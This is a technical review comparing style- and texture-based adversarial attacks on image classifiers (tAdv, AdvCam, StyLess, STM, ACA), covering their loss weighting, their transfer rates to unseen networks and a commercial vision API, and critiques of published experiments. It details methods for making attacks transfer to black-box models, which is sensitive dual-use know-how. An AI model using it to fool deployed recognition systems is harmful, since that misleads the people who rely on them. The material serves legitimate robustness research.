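Gram losses are known to be unstable because flat and high-contrast feature maps can have the same Gram matrix. To test how general the problem is, Risser and colleagues generated random feature statistics for up to 64 channels. In every case, they could change the variance of the responses without changing the Gram matrix. A picture's contrast can therefore drift during optimisation. The researchers saw Gram-based methods become unstable as the number of steps grew, and uneven brightness got worse in larger pictures.

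Some styles are more prone to this than others. *Characterizing and Improving Stability in Neural Style Transfer* (2017) describes a test of twelve style-transfer networks, one for each style, on videos with no motion, so any difference between successive frames had to come from the method. Styles whose Gram matrix had a larger trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) tended to flicker more.

A heavy style weight makes the problem worse. *Quantitative Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2018) gives the plausible explanation that the content loss resists large changes in the scale of the features at moderate style weights, but counts for too little at very high ones. The features can then drift to values that fit the Gram matrix but resemble neither the style image nor the photograph. In tests with style weights between 2,000 and 10,000, the method of Gatys and colleagues often transferred the style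 poorly and damaged the outlines of objects. A lower weight would have improved both, so such a picture is not on the frontier.

With cross-layer matrices, which largely remove the ambiguity, Yeh and colleagues saw an ordinary trade-off in which heavier weights gave more style but less coherent outlines. The instability is therefore a greater concern for AdvCam, which uses within-layer matrices, than for tAdv. AdvCam's adversarial loss could change a stain's contrast without a matching rise in the style loss. This might help fool the classifier, but viewers could still see the uneven contrast.

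Yeh and Tang avoid choosing a weight by multiplying the style and content losses. The gradient of the product is

content loss · gradient of style loss + style loss · gradient of content loss

so the size of each loss sets the weight of the other, and the balance adjusts as the picture changes. They found that this often gave better-looking pictures with clearer outlines. Multiplying by AdvCam's adversarial loss would not work, though. That loss turns negative once the attack gets ahead, and from then on worse camouflage would lower the product.

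### Four settings of tAdv

Bhattad and colleagues tested two texture weights, each with one round and with up to three. They made all the pictures on ResNet-50. The ResNet-152 and JPEG columns give the share of pictures that the network misclassified, counting any wrong class. For the JPEG column, the network is ResNet-50, and the pictures were compressed at quality 75.

| α | Rounds | Targeted success, ResNet-50 | Misclassified by ResNet-152 | Misclassified after JPEG | Preference score |
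|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 99.00% | 10.9% | 32.89% | 0.433 |
| 250 | up to 3 | 100% | 15.21% | 36.33% | 0.425 |
| 1000 | 1 | 99.88% | 19.12% | 31.49% | 0.412 |
| 1000 | up to 3 | 100% | 22.28% | 35.23% | 0.406 |

The trade-off shows in misclassification by ResNet-152, which roughly doubles from the first row to the last while the preference score falls at every step. Success on ResNet-50 is too close to 100% in every row to show it usefully. By the formula used earlier, the drop in preference score from 0.433 to 0.406 means that people spotted the altered picture in about 19% of pairs instead of 13%.

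Bhattad and colleagues describe this drop as not significant. It is about three standard errors if all the judgements were independent, but less than one standard error if the ten answers on each pair are treated as a single judgement. The consistent order of the four scores suggests a real decline, but its size is uncertain.

The size of the pixel change does not predict how the settings rank, either by people's preference or by how many pictures fool the classifier. Three rounds at α = 250 changed the pictures more than one round at α = 1000 (average L₂ distance 0.061 against 0.056), but fooled ResNet-152 less often. People slightly preferred the pictures from the three rounds, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

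Against JPEG compression, however, extra rounds raised the misclassification rate by almost four points at either texture weight, while raising α from 250 to 1000 lowered the rate slightly. Bhattad and colleagues also tested five versions of feature squeezing. Extra rounds helped the attack in all ten comparisons, and a higher α weakened it in eight of ten. They conclude that extra rounds help against defences, but that more texture weight does not necessarily help.

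The relative weight of the cross-entropy may explain the difference. With β fixed, raising α from 250 to 1000 cuts that weight to a quarter. The pictures then depend less on the gradient of ResNet-50 and more on borrowed texture, which other networks may also respond to. JPEG-compressed pictures still have to fool ResNet-50, so a lower cross-entropy weight could be a disadvantage there. The three-round version also requires high confidence from ResNet-50 before it stops, so compression can probably reduce that confidence somewhat without undoing the attack.

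However, raising the cross-entropy weight β to ten times its standard value slightly lowered targeted success on uncompressed images, to between 95% and 97%, perhaps because 14 steps are too few to balance two strong, competing loss terms.

### AdvCam's weight and region

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam's main weight, λ, on 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes. They varied λ from 1,000 to 10,000 and the side of a square region from 40 to 120 pixels, and chose the style, the region's position and the target class at random. Increasing λ raised the success rate by up to 20% when the region was fixed, and enlarging the region raised it by up to 40% when λ was fixed. Both figures seem to be percentage points. Untargeted attacks were much easier than targeted ones, and the targeted success rate fell when the target class had to rank first rather than just in the top five.

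It makes sense that a larger region helps more, because it allows every change that a smaller region inside it would allow, and many more. A square with sides of 120 pixels covers 29% of a 224 by 224 picture, while one with sides of 40 covers 3%. λ only selects a compromise among the changes that the region permits, so enlarging the region can make better compromises available. But a larger region also makes more of the altered surface visible.

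This experiment measures only the strength of the attack. Duan and colleagues did not have people rate the pictures at each λ and region size, so the loss of naturalness is unknown. They acknowledge that random styles and positions make for poor camouflage. An attacker who chose the style and position carefully might get a better result at the same λ.

Their usual search raises λ in steps of 1,000, so the first step doubles the weight, while the last raises it by only 11%. A picture that needed a λ of 1,100 would get 2,000, almost twice the necessary weight. Trying values between the last failure and the first success would be an easy way to reduce the visible change.

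They also compared the camouflage losses on three pictures, with λ fixed at 2,000, starting with the style loss alone and then adding the content loss and the smoothness loss. The content loss clearly helped preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp. The smoothness loss made surfaces only slightly smoother in all three examples. This fits their advice to treat both losses as optional, though three pictures judged by eye cannot show how often either loss matters.

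### A limit instead of a weight

The feature space attack controls the change of style mainly through a limit on each channel's factor. The total loss may still be falling when a factor reaches 1.5 and the limit stops it, so the gradients do not have to cancel there.

Xu and colleagues plotted people's preference and ResNet-50's accuracy under attack at each limit. Of the three main papers, theirs shows the trade-off most directly, because it reports human preference and attack strength at the same settings. A higher limit still allows every change that a lower one did, so raising it cannot weaken an ideal attack. But people chose the altered pictures less often at the highest limits. The average of 41.9% covers all these limits, not just the standard limit of 1.5.

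A curve like this also allows a fairer comparison between attacks. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) compares four pixel attacks, first with the same limit of 16 out of 255, and then with whatever limit each attack needs to succeed about half the time. The second comparison shows which attack's images look best at a given strength.

The published results for tAdv don't allow such a comparison with BIM. Ordinary BIM had a better preference score than tAdv's standard setting, but ResNet-152 misclassified only 1.08% of its pictures, compared with 10.9% for tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues also had people judge enlarged versions of BIM, which would be a closer match in strength, but their ResNet-152 table includes only ordinary BIM.

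## Do the attacks transfer to other models?

An attacker without access to the target model has to make the images on a surrogate and hope they transfer. Bhattad and colleagues report that their attacks transfer better than earlier ones, which they attribute to large, structured changes. AdvCam's published test covered only transfer to a second copy of the same architecture, so most of the evidence on borrowed texture comes from tAdv. The table shows how often images made on ResNet-50 fooled two other networks, with tAdv in its standard setting.

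| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| tAdv | 24.51% | 34.84% |
| cAdv (colour) | 28.56% | 31.00% |
| BIM (norm-bounded) | 17.33% | 12.95% |
| CW (smallest change) | 16.50% | 11.00% |
| Spatial attack (shifts pixels) | 5.23% | 8.90% |

The paper's caption confusingly describes an attack on "models from the column" and a test on "models from the rows", which seems to reverse the roles if "column" means the headings across the top. The table here takes ResNet-50 as the surrogate because Bhattad and colleagues write elsewhere that they made the images for their transfer tests on it. On the other reading, images made on ResNet-50 would have fooled DenseNet-121 in 21.16% of cases and VGG-19 in 20.21%. tAdv beats BIM either way, because the paper lists both under the same conditions.

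Bhattad and colleagues also don't state what counts as success in this test, but any wrong answer is a more likely criterion than the target class. Their phrase "transferable for targeted attacks" suggests that the second network had to choose the target class. However, tAdv made ResNet-152 choose any wrong class for only 10.9% of images, so it would be odd if it made DenseNet-121 choose one particular class more than twice as often. If any wrong answer counted, DenseNet-121 probably misclassifies no more than about 5% of the unaltered photographs, since even the spatial attack reached only 5.23%, and so most of tAdv's 24.51% is probably due to the attack.

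BIM and CW are weak baselines for transfer, though, because they make much smaller changes than tAdv and were not designed to transfer. Newer pixel attacks transfer much better. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports that one of them, P2FA, fooled eight unseen networks on an average of 81.3% of images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

### A comparison on ten networks

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test when they introduced ACA, their diffusion-based attack. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted every misclassified image as a success, including those a network gets wrong without any attack. The table gives average success rates on the other networks for images made on ResNet-50. It omits one attack that bends the shapes in a picture, which barely transferred.

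| Attack | All nine unseen networks | Five convolutional | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| ACE (colour) | 14.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| ColorFool (colour) | 17.2% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| ReColorAdv (colour) | 23.7% | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| tAdv (texture) | 26.0% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| cAdv (colour) | 32.0% | 35.6% | 27.6% |
| SAE (colour) | 36.4% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
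| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 41.9% | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 59.5% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

tAdv's 25.97% is about 19 points above the error rate on unaltered photographs. Chen and colleagues conclude that texture attacks transfer less well than colour attacks, but that is true of only three of the six colour attacks they tested. ACA transfers far better than any of them. Its average is close to the 57.5% that Jiang and colleagues later measured for their momentum version of Diff-PGD.

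The transformer average somewhat overstates tAdv's success against transformers because it includes MobileViT, a small network that mixes convolution with a transformer's attention layers. tAdv fooled MobileViT on 35.9% of images. The other three, ViT-B, Swin-B and PVT-v2, misclassified only 15% to 17% of tAdv's images, and between 3.5% and 8.9% of the unaltered ones. Images made with a transformer, ViT-B, as the surrogate fooled Swin-B and PVT-v2 about as rarely as images made on ResNet-50 did, but they fooled the convolutional MobileNet-v2 39.5% of the time.

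Chen and colleagues also attacked two ResNets that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. They made the attack images using ViT-B, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary ResNet-50 shown images that were also made using ViT-B.

| Network | Errors on unaltered photographs | Errors on tAdv images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 25.8% | 18.8 points |
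| Debiased ResNet-50 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 12.3 points |
| Shape-ResNet | 6.7% | 25.4% | 18.7 points |

One training method reduced the damage by about a third, and the other made no difference. If tAdv's images transferred mainly because classifiers rely too much on texture, both networks should have resisted them better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Hardening a network against pixel changes can help more. When Jiang and colleagues tested a hardened ViT-B on tAdv images made using an ordinary ViT-B, the hardened network's error rate rose only from 8.4% to 11.3%.

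### How ACA works, and how far to trust its lead

In ACA, the attacker runs the diffusion model Stable Diffusion backwards to find a noise pattern from which it can reproduce the photograph. A text description from a captioning model guides this process. Over ten rounds with momentum, the attacker then makes small changes to the noise, within a fixed limit, to raise the surrogate's error. A weak penalty keeps the new picture close to the photograph. To save memory, ACA treats the derivative of the denoising as a constant, as the faster version of Diff-PGD does. Because the model redraws the whole picture, shape, colour and texture can all change. Reproducing the photograph without an attack raised the average error rate only from 6.8% to 7.4%, so the redrawing alone doesn't explain ACA's success.

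Chen and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and some of their choices favour ACA. They left the older attacks at their default settings, though Natural Color Fool, at least, was designed for transfer. ACA uses momentum, which clearly improved its transfer in their ablation, and it takes about 125 seconds per image, compared with 5 for tAdv. They also don't explain how they chose tAdv's target classes and texture sources. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues repeats the same figures for tAdv and ACA, and the two teams share several members, so it isn't independent confirmation.

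Two other teams have confirmed that ACA transfers well. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) tested it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On eight unseen networks, ACA had an average success rate of 49.6%, compared with 30.0% for Natural Color Fool, a gap similar to the one Chen and colleagues found. Fazlija and colleagues made ACA images on a hardened ResNet-50 and tested them on an ordinary one, whose accuracy fell from 98.9% to 26.6%. Neither team tested tAdv.

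It is less certain that all of these images still show the original object. Chen and colleagues include a few cases in which ACA changed the main subject, and they suspect that inaccurate captions caused this. In a user study in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025), ACA's images scored 0.28 for similarity to the original, while those of DiffAttack, another diffusion attack, scored 0.76. If an attack turns a strawberry into something else, a classifier that gives the image a new label is right, but the test counts the new label as a successful attack, whichever network gives it. Such images may explain some of ACA's even performance across very different architectures.

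An attack with high untargeted transfer may still be unable to make a black-box model give a chosen answer. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues aimed each attack at one of 30 randomly chosen classes. ACA made its surrogate, ResNet-50, classify only 6.0% of images as the target class. On eight unseen networks, the target class was among the top five guesses for just 1.2% to 2.1% of images, whereas five random guesses out of 1,000 classes would include it 0.5% of the time. DiffAttack succeeded on 84.2% of images in the white-box test, but on each unseen network it got the target class into the top five for at most 8.3% of images.

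### Newer attacks and models

NatADiff borrows features of a wrong class more explicitly than tAdv does. Collins and colleagues noticed that photographs that many classifiers get wrong often contain something typical of another class, such as its usual background. NatADiff therefore steers the generated picture slightly towards a prompt naming both classes, such as a banana and a burger, while the surrogate's gradient pushes it towards the wrong class, "banana". To avoid fooling the surrogate through tiny pixel changes, the attack averages the surrogate's scores over several transformed versions of the picture. The attacker can pick the wrong class at random or use the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class.

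With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff fooled eight unseen networks an average of 51.8% of the time when the target class was random and 64.3% when it was similar to the true class. Any misclassification counted as a success. ViT-H, the largest transformer tested, was the hardest to fool, at 36.8% and 45.3%.

These rates need a different baseline because NatADiff generates new pictures instead of altering photographs. The networks misclassified 5.7% of the test photographs, but they may make more mistakes on generated pictures even without an attack. Results from a simpler diffusion attack in the same study suggest that they do. According to Collins and colleagues, this attack only minimally changes what the generator would have produced anyway, yet its images fooled the unseen networks 31.4% of the time. PGD, which also makes small changes but starts from photographs, fooled them 7.3%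 of the time. A picture that combines a burger with a banana may also have no single correct label.

*Latent Transfer Attack* encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, changes the compressed code to raise the surrogate's error, and decodes the result. At each step, it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the image and penalizes pixel changes larger than 16 out of 255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled eight unseen networks on an average of 88.7% of images, and fooled the ViT-B among them on 71.3%.

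People could usually tell that something was wrong with these pictures. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of the attack's images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of unaltered photographs. DiffAttack's images passed as originals 57.0% of the time, but their average transfer rate to the same eight networks was only 45.9%.

Neither study included tAdv. *TRAIL* (2025) introduces another diffusion-based attack and compares it with seven unrestricted attacks, but tAdv is not among them. The 2023 results from Chen and colleagues are therefore still the main evidence on how tAdv transfers to more recent architectures.

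A brief search found no tests of texture-transfer or style-transfer attacks on CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with text, or on other multimodal models. Bhattad and colleagues did attack a captioning network, but with full access to it. Results for other attacks suggest that testing one such model would not show whether the attacks transfer to the rest. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), images made on one version of CLIP disrupted another version's matching of pictures to captions 83.5% of the time. From the same starting version, the attack succeeded only 32.0% of the time against ALBEF, a different picture-and-text model. Images made on ALBEF succeeded against that version of CLIP 62.3% of the time.

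### Why does tAdv transfer poorly?

tAdv fools its surrogate on about 99% of images and an average unseen network on about a quarter. One possible reason is that the adversarial term fits the surrogate too closely. The gradient finds any detail that moves ResNet-50 towards the target class, including quirks that other networks don't share.

Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in their diffusion attack, APA. Averaging the gradient over many intermediate versions of the picture raised success on unseen networks from 48.3% to 62.4%, but lowered it from 96.8% to 92.1% on the surrogate, the network the attack was built on.

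Two of the colour attacks also fit this explanation. Natural Color Fool, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), recolours each kind of object with realistic colours from a library. It tries 50 random combinations on the surrogate, keeps the most harmful one and fine-tunes it through a three-by-three matrix that mixes the colour channels. SAE (Semantic Adversarial Examples) changes only the hue and saturation of the whole picture. Fine-tuning nine numbers, or adjusting two in SAE's case, leaves far less room to exploit a network's quirks than adjusting 150,528 pixel values. Both attacks fooled ResNet-50 less often than tAdv did (91.4% and 88.0%, compared with 99.0%), but they transferred better. However, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier colour attacks transferred poorly because they had too little freedom to change the picture, which is almost the opposite explanation. Large colour changes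 may help transfer more than a small number of settings does.

In the results from Chen and colleagues, Swin-B misclassified 15.2% of the tAdv images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 15.9% of those made with MobileNet-v2 and 16.3% of those made with ViT-B. The choice of surrogate hardly mattered, even though gradients from such different networks should exploit different details. Swin-B's errors therefore probably come from the borrowed texture, which stays the same whichever surrogate is used, or from general damage to the picture. The surrogate's gradient seems to add little that transfers to Swin-B.

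This makes the second explanation more important. tAdv measures texture only with VGG-19, so it may match patterns that matter to VGG-19 and its close relatives but not to other networks. The results of Bhattad and colleagues seem to support this at first, because VGG-19 was the easiest unseen network for tAdv to fool. But it was also the easiest for cAdv, which doesn't use VGG-19 at all:

| Surrogate | Unseen networks | tAdv | cAdv |
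|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19, DenseNet-121 | 34.84%, 24.51% | 31.00%, 28.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 32.56%, 21.16% | 29.43%, 18.13% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gap between tAdv's success rates on VGG-19 and on the other unseen network was about 8 points larger than the same gap for cAdv. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the two gaps were practically equal. VGG-19 may simply be easier to fool. Attacks based on VGG features can also transfer well. The latent attack transferred best when its surrogate was VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, and it then fooled unseen networks on about 98% of images. That attack used the classifier's gradient rather than Gram matrices, so the comparison is only indirect.

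*Latent Transfer Attack* proposes a third explanation: fine, noise-like detail depends on the architecture, while broad, smooth changes affect features that many networks share. If so, tAdv's changes, which are mostly fine detail, should make it transfer less well. The latent attack's changes are much smoother than those of the pixel attacks in the comparison. But when its developers smoothed them further, by regularly blurring the change to the compressed code, average success fell from 96.8% to 82.0% (these averages include the surrogate). The blurring also made the pictures more similar to the originals, so the smaller change may have cancelled any benefit from smoothness. In the test by Chen and colleagues, cAdv, whose changes are also smooth, transferred better than tAdv from ResNet-50 but not from ViT-B.

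Researchers could separate the first two explanations with a single experiment. They would make two sets of tAdv images from the same photographs and texture sources, one using texture statistics from VGG-19 and the other using statistics from a transformer. For each set, they would run the attack without the cross-entropy term, with that term computed on one surrogate, and with it averaged over several surrogates. All six versions would have to change the photographs by the same amount, and the test networks could not be used to make the images or choose the texture sources. If tAdv fits its surrogate too closely, averaging over several should improve transfer with either source of statistics. If VGG-19's statistics are the problem, switching to the transformer's should improve transfer even without the cross-entropy term, especially to other transformers.

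## Can style transfer help pixel attacks transfer?

tAdv and AdvCam leave the borrowed texture in the finished picture. Two methods from 2023 use style transfer only while computing the attack. The finished picture is the original photograph plus a norm-bounded perturbation, which changes no pixel value by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so the photograph keeps its own style. The purpose of the styling is to make the perturbation depend less on the surrogate, so that it also fools other models.

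### Restyling the surrogate

Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, restyle the surrogate model instead of the photograph. They split the classifier after an early block of layers and insert a step that renormalises each channel with Huang and Belongie's formula, which gives it a new mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Liang and Xiao call σ the variance, but the formula needs a standard deviation, as in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021).) The new values blend the style of the unaltered photograph x with that of a randomly chosen image s:

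μ = β · (λ · μₓ + (1 − λ) · μₛ)
σ = γ · (λ · σₓ + (1 − λ) · σₛ)

The attacker draws λ at random between 0 and 0.2, so most of the blend comes from the other image. The factors β and γ vary by channel and lie between 0 and 2. The channel (1, 0, 2, 1) from the earlier example has mean 1 and deviation 0.71. If the other image has mean 2 and deviation 1.41, then λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and γ = 1.5 give a new mean of 0.95 and a new deviation of 2.02. The channel becomes (0.95, −1.90, 3.80, 0.95).

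The rest of the classifier takes these responses as input, so StyLess doesn't need the decoder that the feature space attack uses. Each stylised model still has to give the photograph the correct label, or at least the same label as the plain surrogate. If it doesn't, the attacker draws new values.

Renormalising also cancels some of a perturbation's effects. If the perturbation raises every response in the channel by 0.2, the mean rises by 0.2 too, and subtracting the mean removes the change. A perturbation that only shifts the means and deviations at this layer therefore has no effect on a stylised model.

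### The loss gap

Liang and Xiao tracked the loss of a plain ResNet-50 and of its stylised versions during two ordinary attacks, BIM and BIM with momentum. A higher loss means the model is closer to a mistake. The plain model's loss rose much faster than the stylised models' losses, and the gap widened with every step.

To explain this, they split the loss into a content part, which they expect other models to share, and a smaller style part specific to each model. An attack that uses only the plain model's gradient increasingly raises that model's style part, which doesn't help it fool other models.

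The experiment doesn't measure the two parts separately, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack will usually raise the loss of the model whose gradient it uses faster than the loss of any altered copy. A copy with random noise in the same layer might show just as large a gap. Style plausibly causes some of the gap because of renormalisation's cancelling effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

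StyLess closes the gap by also attacking the stylised models. At each step it computes one gradient from the plain surrogate and ten from newly drawn stylised versions, adds them up, and takes a sign step with momentum. The stated objective gives the plain model as much weight as all the stylised models together, but the published algorithm gives it one eleventh of the total weight.

### What StyLess gains

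Liang and Xiao ran 50-step untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows success rates without and then with StyLess, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last two columns are for networks hardened by adversarial training.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 72.8 → 88.8% | 46.2 → 68.3% | 21.6 → 34.6% | 14.1 → 21.5% |
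| BIM with momentum | 82.9 → 94.1% | 59.2 → 78.9% | 31.5 → 47.1% | 20.8 → 31.0% |
| The same, with random resizing and shifting | 98.6 → 99.7% | 90.2 → 98.4% | 69.2 → 89.6% | 54.6 → 72.2% |
| The same, with rescaled brightness as well | 98.6 → 99.2% | 96.2 → 99.2% | 88.0 → 93.1% | 77.8 → 84.5% |

StyLess helped in every case. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, it raised BIM's success against Inception-v3 even more, from 55.7% to 88.7%. When the attacker combined three surrogates and used smaller pixel limits, StyLess raised success against the hardened Inception-v3 from 67.6% to 85.1% with a limit of 8, and from 36.5% to 50.0% with a limit of 4.

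The strongest of the four attacks in the table changed the top label from Google's Cloud Vision service for 75.6% of the photographs on its own and 85.2% with StyLess. The service doesn't use all of ImageNet's classes, so Liang and Xiao counted any change to the top label as a success. Some of the new labels may also have been correct.

The comparison with plain BIM gives StyLess an advantage because StyLess computes eleven gradients per step instead of one. Averaging gradients over varied models or images often improves transfer by itself. A fairer control would use ten versions of the surrogate with random changes unrelated to style.

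### Restyling the image

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) restyle the image and leave the surrogate model unchanged. A classifier trained on images in several styles does better on a style it has never seen, so they reason that a perturbation computed on several styles might work better against an unseen model.

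Their Style Transfer Method (STM) takes ten steps. In each one, the attacker

1. makes 20 copies of the current image with a style-transfer network, each in a random style
2. mixes each copy xₛ in equal parts with the original photograph x and adds random noise r of up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, which gives 0.5 · x + 0.5 · xₛ + r
3. computes the surrogate's gradient for each mixed picture
4. averages the 20 gradients, adds momentum, and changes each pixel of the current image by up to 1.6, within the overall limit of 16.

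The styles come from random numbers fed to the network, so the attacker doesn't need style images. As published, the algorithm computes the gradient for the pixels of the mixed picture and applies it directly to the current image, without passing it back through the style-transfer network. This saves computation, but it assumes that changes that help in the mixed picture also help at the same place in the photograph.

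The surrogate may misclassify a strongly stylised picture before the attack begins, and the gradient is then a poor guide. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tune the style-transfer network until four classifiers classify more of its pictures correctly. All four are also targets in some of the tests, so those tests aren't strictly black-box.

The strongest rival in their comparison is S²IM, which randomly alters the frequency components of the picture. It also averages 20 gradients per step, so the comparison is fairer than the one between StyLess and BIM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the untargeted success rates were:

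| Target | S²IM | STM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 82.4% |
| Hardened Inception-v3 (two versions) | 58.2%, 56.2% | 68.3%, 68.1% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | 34.9% | 46.3% |

Across the four surrogates Ge and colleagues tried, STM's average lead was 7.5 points on the hardened networks but only 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, it had almost no lead on ordinary networks. When they attacked three surrogates at once, STM averaged 90.3% on five unseen networks, compared with 85.4% for S²IM.

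### How much is due to style?

Ge and colleagues also added the parts of STM one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The second column shows six classifiers' accuracy on the pictures without any attack, and the third shows the average attack success rate on the six unseen networks in the table above.

| Version | Accuracy on the pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 91.5% (measured without the noise) | 35.9% |
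| With styling | 30.5% | 44.6% |
| With a fine-tuned style network | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| With the original mixed in | 81.6% | 74.3% |

Styling alone added about 9 points, less than half of what mixing the original back in added. Without fine-tuning and mixing, STM would also have been far behind S²IM, which averaged 66.9% on the same networks. Style variation helps mostly when it is mild enough for classifiers to recognise the picture.

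The gains from fine-tuning don't seem to depend much on the overlap between the fine-tuning classifiers and the targets. Fine-tuning raised success by 14.1 points against Inception-v4, which was one of the fine-tuning classifiers, and by 15.0 points against Inception-ResNet-v2, which wasn't. But the two networks are related, so some of the advantage of fine-tuning with Inception-v4 may have carried over to Inception-ResNet-v2.

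Liang and Xiao likewise found that a moderate change of style worked best. Attack success dropped sharply when they altered the style so much that the stylised models began to misclassify ordinary photographs. Restyling an early layer usually worked best, and restyling one of the last few layers worked worst. With ResNet-50, varying only the deviations improved the average success rate by around 5 points, while varying only the means barely helped. The deviation may matter more because it scales the gradient that passes back through the inserted step.

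### STM under common settings

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the attack and the pixel limit are the same. In Liang and Xiao's test, plain BIM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled MobileNet-v2 on 77.1% of images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.6% for the same attack and pair of networks. Liang and Xiao took 50 steps of size 8, while Wang and colleagues took ten steps of size 1.6. They may also have used different pretrained versions of the networks, which Wang and colleagues warn can affect the results.

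The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks, all with a limit of 16, and mostly uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It doesn't include StyLess. STM came fifth of the 19 attacks that transform the input image. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 73.0% for STM, including attacks on the surrogate itself. On the other twelve models and defences, STM averages 70.9%, compared with 33.1% for BIM with momentum. The table breaks these results down by type of target.

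| Attack | What it does to the image | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with momentum | Nothing | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| S²IM (here called SSM) | Alters frequencies | 86.1% | 67.8% | 53.1% |
| STM | Changes the style | 89.1% | 71.9% | 59.3% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 94.4% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | Bends shapes | 96.9% | 70.5% | 60.5% |
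| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 93.3% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| OPS | Combines many transformations with random perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

STM again did relatively well against defences and beat S²IM. But changing the style has no clear advantage over shuffling or bending the picture, and OPS is far ahead of all of them. Two people worked on both the benchmark and STM, but STM's fifth place doesn't suggest they favoured it. Newer attacks have probably widened the gap. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an average of 85.5% for its best version, which changes the image's perspective, and 77.1% for BSR, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its comparison doesn't include STM or StyLess.

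STM is much weaker at producing a chosen wrong class. With 300 steps, it made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 99.9% of images, but its average success rate on the other twelve models and defences was only 10.7%, compared with 53.0% for L2T.

### Does style help or harm transfer?

Liang and Xiao believe an attack transfers badly if it relies on the surrogate's style features. Bhattad and colleagues believe their attacks transfer well because the changes are large and structured, and they stress how much classifiers depend on texture. They cite *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). That paper also introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting. Networks trained on it rely less on texture.

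The two claims are compatible. StyLess tries to stop a small perturbation from exploiting the surrogate's particular response to style. tAdv adds texture from another image, measures that texture with VGG-19 rather than the surrogate, and sets no limit on the size of the change. Many networks could associate a spiral shell texture with "nautilus" even if ResNet-50's exact response to a little extra contrast is unique to it.

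They also mean different things by style. The layer that StyLess inserts resets each channel's mean and standard deviation but preserves the correlations between channels, which are a large part of what Gram matrices capture. A StyLess perturbation may therefore still change texture as tAdv defines it. The feature space attack is much closer to the opposite of StyLess, because it searches for harmful values of the same kind of statistics that StyLess resets.

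Neither claim has strong direct support. Liang and Xiao show that stylised surrogates improve transfer, but they don't show that the resulting perturbations contain less style. On average, tAdv fooled an unseen network on only about a quarter of images.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature "non-robust". Liang and Xiao use the word for style features that they expect to hinder transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) instead uses it for patterns that help a classifier predict the right class but that a small perturbation can flip. It argues that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar patterns of this kind from the same data. On that view, a style feature could be non-robust and still transfer well if other networks use it too.

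*Going Further* (2023) gives another reason not to equate "non-robust" with "hard to transfer". Stopping a surrogate's training early is known to improve transfer, and some researchers attributed this to the kind of features the network has learned by then. But in tests on CIFAR-10, early stopping helped about equally whether the surrogate had learned from robust or non-robust features.

It also isn't clear that ordinary pixel attacks rely mainly on style. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) tested attacks computed on an edge-detection network against an ordinary ResNet-50 and one that had also trained on Stylized-ImageNet and so relied more on shape. BIM with momentum left the shape-based network's accuracy 6 points lower than the ordinary one's, while a variant of the same attack left it 6 points higher. The result shows that small pixel changes can exploit either kind of feature,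 but it doesn't refute Liang and Xiao, because attacks computed on an edge detector may naturally target shape.

An attacker could combine the two ideas by computing tAdv's cross-entropy on stylised versions of ResNet-50 and leaving the texture loss unchanged. If both claims are right, the resulting images should fool more unseen networks with the same amount of transferred texture.
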